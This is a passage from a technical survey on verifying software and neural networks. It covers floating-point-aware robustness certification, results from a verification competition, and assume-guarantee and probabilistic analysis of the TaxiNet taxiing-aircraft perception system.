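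A harness usually calls the library in only one way. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which a harness opens a block of data, reads from it once and closes it. The library's read function compares each request with the total size of the block instead of the amount remaining, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but it covers only programs that read once. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proving these harnesses is harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

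They argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove something to what to prove. Some measurements support this. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), where agents fix real software issues, requiring a proof in addition to a supplied specification changed token use by less than 6%. Agents used about 438,000 input tokens per task when they had to produce everything themselves, and about 376,000 when they received the specification. In the xv6 project, adapting the proofs to a new version of the kernel took a median of 35 minutes of agent time. The slowest update, in which a specification changed as well as the code, took 12.2 hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing specifications was the slowest part of the work, although they didn't measure its share of the total.

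Writing a specification can be cheap. *Specula* (2026) describes software that writes TLA+ models of existing systems and checks them with a model checker. The software processed 48 systems at a median cost of \$57 each, and most of the money went on producing the models and connecting them to the code. Model checking is less demanding than proof, but the result suggests that the main expense is the time people spend judging whether a specification sets the right requirements. None of these studies measured that time.

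The xv6 project gives an idea of how much there is to review. Its files contain about 1.6 million lines, but a reader can ignore nearly all of them because Rocq checks the proofs. To know what the main theorem means, the reader still has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines.

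## Networks verified in real arithmetic and run in floating point

The proofs so far treated the learned component as an unknown that may output anything. Researchers can also verify a small network directly, because its weights define a mathematical function and a tool can prove properties of that function. The program that runs the network implements this function and should refine it, as seL4's C code refines its specification. Refinement is difficult because the function works on real numbers, whereas a computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds the result of almost every operation.

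The simplest networks are a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of numbers called biases and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $x$ is the input and $z_0 = x$, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell).$$

The last layer of a classifier has no ReLU and outputs a score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

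### Local robustness

Nobody can define in logic what a broken lamp looks like, so a proof about an image classifier needs a property that is easier to state. The usual choice is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. A network $N$ is robust at input $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$\forall x':\; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(N(x')) = \mathrm{class}(N(x)).$$

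Suppose the online shop uses a network to sort customers' photos into "broken" and "intact". If the network is robust at a photo, faint noise can't change its answer, but the answer may still be wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applied a robustness check to 500,000 test cases from a particle-physics task. The check certified 82.9% of the answers as robust, but only 62.7% were both certified and correct, so about one answer in five was wrong and would have stayed wrong under small changes.

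A quick way to prove robustness uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Let the margin $m_j(x)$ be the winning class's score minus the score of another class $j$, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz constant for this margin. Moving the input by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ then lowers the margin by at most $L_j\varepsilon$. The answer can't change if, for every other class $j$,

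$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon.$$

If the photo scores 4.0 for "broken" and 1.5 for "intact", the margin is 2.5. With a Lipschitz constant of 6, the check succeeds for a radius of 0.3, because 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 is less than the margin, but fails for a radius of 0.5, because 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 is greater.

The Lipschitz bound is computed from the network's weights. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector, and ReLU never moves two values further apart. The product of the layers' spectral norms, with an adjustment for the last layer, therefore limits how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input. This bound assumes maximum stretching at every layer at once, so the check rejects many inputs at which the network is robust. But the check takes only milliseconds per input, and Murray notes that recent work has applied it to models with a billion parameters.

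### What network verifiers can handle

Slower tools follow the network's calculation more closely. In bound propagation, the tool starts with a range for each input value and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the final ranges are too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as whether or not a certain ReLU outputs zero, and tries again on each.

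An annual competition has compared these tools since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It also beat six other tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems.

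The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. ACAS Xu is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each. Several tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can vary in those networks. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 varying inputs, the winner solved 80% of the problems that remained after the proposers removed the easiest ones, each within 100 seconds.

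Today's large language models are much bigger than any of these networks. The competition's language benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only what the classifier does with those numbers.

The verifiers can have bugs too. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to supply proofs of the properties they report as verified.

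Rounding can even affect which verifier's answer counts as correct. Verification competitions before 2026 accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only to within a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the organisers could count both as correct. In 2026 they ran every proposed counterexample in a fixed software environment and stopped treating near misses as refutations. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this environment also rounds, so its output may differ from the result in real arithmetic, which many verifiers assume.

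### A sum that depends on its order

Single precision, a common number format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but only even numbers just above that. Under the usual rounding rule, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again, so the order of a sum can change its result:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

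Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so both orders give 1 there. The same problem appears in double precision at $2^{53}$.

Each neuron in a network may add up hundreds or thousands of numbers. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can also vary from one run to the next.

### Bounds on the wrong network

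Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output in real arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program might produce.

Let $r(x, \mathcal{E})$ be the set of margins that the program can produce for input $x$ in environment $\mathcal{E}$, which includes the number format and the possible orders of addition. For a neighbourhood $D$ of the original input, the deployed network needs a proof that

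$$\forall x' \in D\;\; \forall z \in r(x', \mathcal{E}):\; z \ge 0.$$

A theoretically sound verifier proves this only for the exact margins, and the three-term sum shows why that isn't enough. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds both outwards. In single precision, a verifier that subtracts first gets the interval [1, 1] without any rounding. This contains the true sum but not the 0 that a computer gets by adding from left to right. A verifier that also works from left to right gets [0, 2], which contains both results.

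Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed network always performs its operations in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, a verifier that follows just one order may miss results that the deployed network can produce. They suspect that finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results is NP-hard. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it only describes the mathematical network more accurately, not the deployed one.

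One study tested eight existing verifiers on versions of a handwritten-digit classifier altered to work normally under some ways of computing and misclassify nearly every image under others. All eight missed the altered behaviour in at least two of these networks.

Every tool gave misleading results for two networks. One was designed to react to a change in precision, which cut its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. The other reacts to rare orders of addition. It did not fail in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, although it could under floating-point arithmetic. These failures require someone to tamper with the weights, so they matter most to developers who download networks from untrusted sources. Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect building one to require strong assumptions about the deployment environment.

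### False certificates from a verified certifier

The Lipschitz check is cautious enough that its slack might absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this idea on a formally verified certifier that James Tobler, Murray and a colleague had published in 2025. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but its certificates are sound only if the network also runs in real arithmetic, as Tobler's team had pointed out.

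Murray used the three networks from the earlier work, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). A robustness certificate for an input is false if the running program classifies some other input within the certified radius differently. Murray's search found 30 false certificates for each network, at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard radii for these networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, at least tens of thousands of times larger. The search also constructed the certified inputs, placing them extremely close to the boundary between two classes.

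Murray then searched for false certificates at the standard radii, starting from ordinary test images, and found none. This suggests that the old certifier is sound in practice for these networks and images. Murray attributes the result to the networks' tiny rounding errors, which the certifier never examines.

In a third experiment, Murray made the errors larger by adding large numbers to the networks that cancel almost perfectly in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. In the MNIST network, this increased the errors by a factor of about a million, while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, so the old certifier couldn't detect the change and still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

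| Altered network | Radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss cases. Murray rechecked every pair of images in exact arithmetic and confirmed that each pair lies within the radius and passes the old certifier's check. The old certifier's proof is valid, but it falsely assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, and altering the weights can make that error matter for ordinary images.

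### Adding an allowance for rounding

Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. A larger Lipschitz constant can't cover that shift, because the constant is multiplied by the distance between the inputs, which can be close to zero. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the network in real arithmetic and adds a separate allowance for rounding.

The allowance has to hold for every input within the radius, including those that nobody will ever run. The certifier first needs a limit $r_\ell$ on the size of the exact values at each layer. For a ReLU network, with $\|W_\ell\|$ as the spectral norm, this is

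$$r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon, \qquad r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\, r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|.$$

It then computes a limit $D_\ell$ on the distance between the exact values and the floating-point values:

$$D_0 = 0, \qquad D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell(r_{\ell-1}).$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ is slightly larger than the spectral norm and bounds how much the layer can magnify errors from earlier layers. The term $\beta_\ell$ covers the layer's own rounding errors, which grow with the size of the values it receives.

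These formulas fail if a number overflows by exceeding the largest value the format can hold. Before computing $D_\ell$, the certifier therefore checks that no sum in the layer can overflow when the incoming values have magnitudes up to $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$. It alternates between this check and the computation of $D_\ell$, one layer at a time. The network receives its input without rounding, so $D_0 = 0$ and the procedure can start without circularity.

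The argument resembles the simulation proof for the refund gate. The exact and floating-point values are related if they differ by at most $D_\ell$, and each layer maps related values to values that are related under a new bound.

At the last layer, these limits give two bounds on the error in a margin: $E_{\mathrm{ctr}}$ at the original input $x$, and $E_{\mathrm{ball}}$ at any input $x'$ within the radius. Both depend on the competing class $j$. If $\hat m_j$ is the margin of the running network, then

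$$\begin{aligned}
\hat m_j(x') &\ge m_j(x') - E_{\mathrm{ball}} \\
&\ge m_j(x) - L_j\varepsilon - E_{\mathrm{ball}} \\
&\ge \hat m_j(x) - E_{\mathrm{ctr}} - L_j\varepsilon - E_{\mathrm{ball}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line passes from the running network to the mathematical one. The second uses the Lipschitz constant, which is valid only for the mathematical network, and the third returns to the running network at the original input. The answer can't change if the last line is positive for every competing class, so the new check is

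$$\hat m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon + E_{\mathrm{ctr}} + E_{\mathrm{ball}}.$$

For the lamp photo, the margin is 2.5 and $L_j\varepsilon$ is 1.8, so the check succeeds if the two rounding bounds add up to less than 0.7.

Any input that passes this check also passes the original one. The mathematical network and the running network therefore give the same answer for every input within the radius that is representable in the number format. Their scores may differ, but if only the answer is visible, the running network refines the mathematical one in this region.

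### The certificates lost

Murray's certifier rejects every false certificate that the searches found. For the altered networks, it certifies nothing at the standard radii, so it may also reject valid certificates.

It rejects some valid certificates for ordinary networks too, because its bounds are worst-case. A developer can recover some of these before deployment by also running the network in double precision. The single-precision rounding error at a given input is at most the measured distance between the single- and double-precision values plus the much smaller error bound for double precision. The double-precision run also gives better estimates of how large the values in each layer can get. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision.

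| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Also using measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

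CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its certificates, and measurements recover about half of the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and its overall size is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Larger inputs lead to larger rounding errors, and the small radius leaves little room for them in the network's margins. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since EMNIST-ByClass uses the same architecture and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

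The precision of the arithmetic matters even more. Allowing for rounding eliminates no certificates in double precision, but Murray's certifier can't certify any inputs in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits.

Murray also compared the certifier with ERAN, an older tool that can account for rounding. When accounting for single-precision rounding on CIFAR-10, ERAN still certified 7% of the correctly classified images that it could certify in real arithmetic, while Murray's certifier still certified 77%. The comparison is imperfect because ERAN checks a smaller neighbourhood of a different shape. Murray also had to modify ERAN, but the change underestimates ERAN's rounding errors, which favours ERAN.

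### A checked theorem and an unchecked program

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant used for xv6. The proofs assume ten standard mathematical facts about spectral norms as axioms and use six more axioms from Rocq's library. Murray developed the proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems.

A separate program issues the certificates. It is about 2,000 lines of Python, also written with AI, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the old certifier's results exactly on the three image networks. The new rounding calculations have no verified program to compare against, so Murray relies on careful auditing.

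A developer therefore has to choose between a verified program with an unrealistic assumption about the network and an unverified program based on a more realistic theorem. Judging by Murray's search, the old certifier's assumption seems to do little harm for an ordinary network at a standard radius. If the network comes from an untrusted source, the new certifier looks safer, because an attacker can exploit the old one without finding a bug in its code.

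The new theorem's rounding bounds are proved on paper for any order of addition, which addresses part of the problem that Szász and colleagues raised, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. The theorem assumes that the computer handles extremely small numbers in the standard way. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, replaces them with zero in single precision. An extension of the theory covers this case, but only on paper. The theory does not cover specialised chips or operations that combine several steps into one, so moving a certified network to new hardware can invalidate its certificates even if no weight changes.

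## Assumptions about what a perception network reports

Even a provably robust network can give a wrong answer. If the network helps steer a vehicle, a wrong answer leads to a wrong command, which moves the vehicle and changes the next camera image. A proof that the vehicle stays safe has to cover this whole loop.

Researchers often use TaxiNet to study this problem. TaxiNet is a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between the plane's heading and that line. A controller steers using these estimates. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) set out to guarantee that the plane never strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away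 from it.

### Sensor, network, controller and dynamics

Let $s_t$ be the plane's true position and heading at step $t$, and let $e_t$ stand for conditions such as the light. One turn of the loop is

$$\begin{aligned}
image_t &= \mathrm{camera}(s_t, e_t), & \hat s_t &= \mathrm{network}(image_t),\\
c_t &= \mathrm{controller}(\hat s_t), & s_{t+1} &= \mathrm{dynamics}(s_t, c_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The safety property is about the true state $s_t$, but the controller receives only the estimate $\hat s_t$. A proof that the controller satisfies the property therefore needs an assumption about how $\hat s_t$ relates to $s_t$.

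Păsăreanu and colleagues divide positions and headings into ranges to keep the model finite. Their smallest version has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (left, straight and right). The controller chooses among three commands.

| Command | Reports that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Turn right | Left and straight; left and heading left; centre and heading left |
| Go straight | Centre and straight; left and heading right; right and heading left |
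| Turn left | Right and straight; right and heading right; centre and heading right |

A plane that turns while heading straight also moves one position sideways. A right turn from the centre therefore takes it to the right-hand position, heading right. From there only a left turn is safe, because going straight would take the plane off the taxiway and another right turn would exceed the angle limit.

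If TaxiNet is always correct, a model checker finds no failure. If its output can be arbitrary, the plane can fail in two steps. TaxiNet twice reports that the plane is centred and heading left, and the controller turns right each time. A proof needs an assumption somewhere between perfect reports and arbitrary ones.

### Deriving the weakest assumption

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the system in two. Let $M_1$ be the controller and dynamics, which engineers can model well, and $M_2$ the camera and network, which they can't. The triple $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ means that whenever $M$ is part of a system that satisfies assumption $A$, that system has property $P$. The basic rule is

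$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true}, M_1 \,\|\, M_2, P\rangle},$$

where $\|$ means that the two parts run together. If the controller and dynamics are safe under $A$, and the camera and network satisfy $A$ unconditionally, the whole system is safe.

Someone still has to find $A$. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute it from $M_1$ and $P$ alone, adapting an algorithm that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software. The result is the weakest assumption $A_w$, which satisfies

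$$M_2 \models A_w \iff M_1 \,\|\, M_2 \models P \quad \text{for every } M_2.$$

It accepts every network that would keep the plane safe and rejects every other. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Combine $M_1$ with an error state that the system enters when it violates $P$, and hide every action that the assumption isn't supposed to mention.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the plane's own movement leads from a state to an error, whatever the network reports, treat that state as an error too.
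3. Group the states that the same visible sequence of actions can lead to. If a group contains an error, the whole group counts as an error.
4. Allow every sequence that $M_1$ never produces, since such a sequence can do no harm.
5. Delete the error state and all transitions into it. What remains is the assumption.

For the three-position taxiway, the assumption allows any first report, because one wrong turn from the centre doesn't take the plane off the taxiway. After a report that causes a right turn, the assumption allows only the three reports that cause a left turn.

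This assumption has 7 states, while the model of the controller and dynamics has 99. With 101 positions, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds on a laptop. For all seven sizes that Păsăreanu and colleagues tried, the assumption for $k$ positions has $3k-2$ states. That is one for each combination of position and heading, except the two that the plane can't reach, which are the leftmost position while heading right and the rightmost while heading left.

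The algorithm can also produce rules about single images. For example, if the plane is on the right and heading right, TaxiNet must report "right and heading right", "right and straight" or "centre and heading right". Two of these reports are wrong, but all three lead to the left turn that the plane needs. A network that meets every such rule satisfies the weakest assumption. The project's industrial partner uses the rules to work out what to require of the network.

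### A monitor that sees only the reports

The second premise of the rule, that the camera and network satisfy $A$, remains unproved. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They propose enforcing $A$ while the plane is moving, using a monitor that checks each report before it reaches the controller and aborts if the report violates $A$.

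The plane needs TaxiNet because it has no direct access to its true position, so the monitor can't use that position either. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore generate a version of the assumption stated only in terms of TaxiNet's reports.

Unreliable reports are enough for the monitor to work because they determine the commands, and in this model the starting point and the commands determine where the plane is. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of true position and heading that the plane can safely reach. After a right turn from the centre, for example, the monitor is in the state for "right and heading right". If TaxiNet then reports "centre and straight", the monitor aborts.

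This is dead reckoning, which requires an accurate starting point and model of the plane's movement. If a gust pushes the plane sideways, the monitor's state no longer matches the plane's position, and the proof doesn't apply. Engineers could include gusts in the model, but then several true positions would fit the same reports, and the assumption would have to rule out any report that is dangerous in one of them. If no sequence of reports is safe for all the possible positions, the assumption permits none, and the plane can't move.

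Aborting also has to be safe. A taxiing plane can usually brake, but a plane about to land can't stop in the air.

The weakest assumption doesn't specify how often the network makes mistakes, so the frequency of aborts has to be estimated from tests. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the probability that the monitor trips for two versions of the network. For both, this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it grows much more slowly for the more accurate network.

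### Replacing the network with a table of errors

The error rates come from a second study, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, which replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often each true state led to each report. If $C(s,\hat s)$ is the number of images with true state $s$ and report $\hat s$, the estimated probability of that report is

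$$\alpha(s,\hat s) = \frac{C(s,\hat s)}{\sum_{y} C(s,y)}.$$

The table for headings is as follows.

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet recognises a left heading much more reliably than a right one. The researchers suggest the camera's position may be the reason.

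Once the table replaces the network, the network's size no longer affects the analysis, and the loop is a Markov chain, a state machine in which each step has a known probability. If $g$ is the controller and $f$ is the dynamics, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the sum of $\alpha(s,\hat s)$ over all reports $\hat s$ for which $f(s, g(\hat s)) = s'$.

Take a plane that starts in the centre, heading straight. TaxiNet reports its position as centre with probability 0.962, right with 0.036 and left with 0.002. The controller turns right if the report is "centre and heading left", "left and heading left" or "left and straight", so the probability of a right turn is

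$$0.962 \times 0.304 + 0.002 \times (0.304 + 0.675) = 0.294.$$

By the same method, the probability of a left turn is 0.045, and the plane goes straight with probability 0.660.

After a wrong right turn, the plane is on the right and heading right, and it needs a left turn. TaxiNet reports a plane on the right as being on the right with probability 0.602 and in the centre with 0.398. The probability of the left turn is therefore

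$$0.398 \times 0.516 + 0.602 \times (0.377 + 0.516) = 0.743,$$

and the plane fails with probability 0.257. After a wrong left turn, the probability of failure is only 0.029, because TaxiNet is so good at recognising a left heading. The total probability of failure by the second report is

$$0.294 \times 0.257 + 0.045 \times 0.029 \approx 0.077.$$

If we continue the calculation, the probability reaches about 49% by the tenth report. These numbers are also the probabilities that the monitor trips, because in this small model it forbids a report only if the plane would fail at the next step. A monitor that stops the plane in about half of all ten-step runs keeps it safe but has little practical use. The rate is high partly because the grid is so coarse that a single wrong turn takes the plane from the centre to the outermost position.

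### When errors persist

The calculation treats each report as an independent draw from the table, but on a real taxiway the same shadow may be in view for several seconds. If the cause of the first wrong turn always prevented the correction too, the probability of failure by the second report would be 0.294 + 0.045, or about 34% instead of 7.7%. The table would be the same in both cases because it counts images individually. The calculation also multiplies the probabilities of position and heading errors as if they were independent, a simplification the researchers acknowledge.

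The same assumption affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested. The safeguard checks the network's internal values and rejects images that TaxiNet is likely to get wrong. It accepts 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on these is 76%, compared with 70% overall. After each rejection, the system takes another image, but it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If the rejections are independent, the probability of giving up at any one step is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But ten pictures of the same dark taxiway are nearly identical, and if one rejection meant that the other nine would follow, the probability would be 17.9%.

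The limited number of test images also makes the estimated error rates uncertain. TaxiNet never reported "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, so the table gives this error a probability of zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 700. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final probability of failure, but the computation became too slow beyond four steps.

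### Bright and dark taxiways

A single table also mixes images taken in different conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet data by brightness. The network's heading estimate was correct for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. Among dark images in which the plane was centred and straight, TaxiNet reported "centre and heading left" for 621 and the correct state for 499.

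Watson and colleagues made a separate table for each condition and calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps on a taxiway with five positions. The plane starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and they assumed the worst about the remaining 10%.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
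| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Random light at each step | Random light at each step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the single mixed table, which would make the system look ten times more dangerous than it is on a bright day and much safer than it is at night.

To avoid repeating the whole computation for every sequence, Watson and colleagues summarise each 20-step scenario with a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}$. An entry of $\mathbf{b}$ is the probability of failing during the scenario from a given starting state, and an entry of $\mathbf{A}$ is the probability of getting safely from one state to another. Two scenarios in a row have the failure vector

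$$\mathbf{b}_1 + \mathbf{A}_1 \mathbf{b}_2,$$

because the plane either fails in the first, or survives it and fails in the second.

This requires knowing the order of the scenarios, and nobody can say in advance when clouds will pass. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule for changing conditions. Let $\varphi$ be a condition on the probabilities of the plane's possible starting states. Suppose that, whenever $\varphi$ holds at the start of a scenario, the plane fails during it with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that $\varphi$ holds again for the planes that survive. If this is true of every scenario on a list, then $k$ scenarios from the list, in any order, satisfy

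$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

The condition $\varphi$ works like an invariant, but on probabilities instead of single states. Watson and colleagues establish the rule with $\varepsilon = 0.306$ for bright and dark taxiways in any order. This bounds the probability of failure at 52% over two scenarios and 97% over ten, which gives little reassurance. For bright scenarios alone, they get $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which bounds the probability of failure at 9.6% over ten.

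The rule is most useful where a scenario carries no risk. For a simulated racing car on straight track, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the bound stays zero at any track length. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are simplified and that readers should treat the high probabilities with caution. The comparison between bright and dark is more informative than either number.

### Perception contracts

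Another approach is to state how wrong the network may be in each situation. In Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a perception contract assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of acceptable reports. Let $R$ be a set of safe states in which the controller can keep the vehicle if all reports are correct. With $h$ for the camera and network together, the contract has to meet two conditions for every $x$ in $R$ and every environment $e$ in a chosen range:

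$$\begin{aligned}
\textbf{Conformance:}\quad & h(x,e) \in M(x),\\
\textbf{Correctness:}\quad & f(x, g(y)) \in R \ \text{ for every } y \in M(x).
\end{aligned}$$

Together, correctness and conformance make $R$ an invariant, so a vehicle that starts in $R$ stays there. The single-image rules for TaxiNet form a contract of this kind, with the seven safe states as $R$. A verifier can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and dynamics, but conformance depends on the camera and network, and researchers have to test it on data.

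Miao and colleagues use contracts to correct reports while the vehicle is moving. The vehicle doesn't know $x$, but it can turn the contract around and ask which true states could have produced the report $y$:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x \mid y \in M(x)\}.$$

The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states in $R$ were the true one. If the car ahead could be between 20 and 35 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 20 metres away. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle in $R$ if the network conforms and a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

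The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe when the controller received the true state. When neural networks estimated the state instead, only the nine combinations in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those journeys were 2.8% slower on average. In the remaining 12, the researchers found from the logs that the true state had been outside the set $M^{-1}(y)$, so conformance had failed. Such failures are unsurprising, because $M^{-1}$ was learned from about 5,000 examples and contained the true state in only 91.2% of test cases.

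The method would be harder to apply to TaxiNet. Braking harder is the cautious choice at any following distance, but a taxiing plane can be too far to either side. In the five-position data, TaxiNet reported "centre" for 38% of the images taken near the far left edge and 24% of those taken near the far right edge. Planes that need opposite corrections can therefore produce the same report, and no single command would be safe for both.

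### Error bounds from complete runs

Data can also provide a numerical limit on the error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the estimate differs from the true state by at most a fixed amount and lets an adversary choose the error at every moment. It computes the starting states from which some sequence of errors leads to failure. The case studies include a taxiing plane. A wide enough limit covers any network's errors, but if the limit is too wide, no starting state counts as safe.

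A single error limit for all states is often too loose for some of them. In the five-position data, TaxiNet gets the position right for 84% of centred planes but only 36% of planes near the far right edge. A limit that covers the edge would allow more errors in the centre than TaxiNet makes there.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the limit vary with the state. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives limits from ranked examples. Suppose they have recorded $N$ complete runs, want a total error probability of at most $\alpha$, and have divided the states into $m$ regions. For each region, they take the largest error in each run and sort these $N$ values from smallest to largest. The limit for the region is the value at position

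$$\left\lceil (N+1)\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\right)\right\rceil.$$

A new run exceeds the limit somewhere in that region with probability at most $\alpha/m$, so the probability that it exceeds any of the $m$ limits is at most $\alpha$. Reachability analysis then computes every state the system can reach while the errors stay within the limits, and the result holds for a new run with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

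With 1,500 runs, $\alpha = 0.05$ and three regions, each region's limit is the 1,476th smallest value, so 24 of the recorded runs can exceed it. With seven regions, it is the 1,491st smallest, and only 9 runs can exceed it. Using more regions lets the limits follow the network's errors more closely, but each limit must hold for more of the runs.

The method uses the largest error in each complete run, so runs must be independent of each other, but errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. For example, a shadow that misleads the network for ten steps doesn't violate the independence assumption, because those errors all belong to one run.

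Waite and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With a single limit, the largest set of possible states had a size of 0.939. Using seven regions reduced it to 0.115. An earlier method, whose limits vary with time, gave 0.225, but the seven-region version took about five times as long to compute. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the controller received the car's true speed and relied on the network only for its position.

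The guarantee applies to new runs with the same controller, starting conditions and kind of images. If an engineer improves the controller, the vehicle may visit different states, so the old runs no longer justify the limits.

### Learned models of the camera

The methods described so far leave the network's calculations out of the proof. The alternative is to include them and replace only the camera with a second neural network, which generates the image the camera would produce in each state. A verifier then analyses both networks together with the controller and dynamics.

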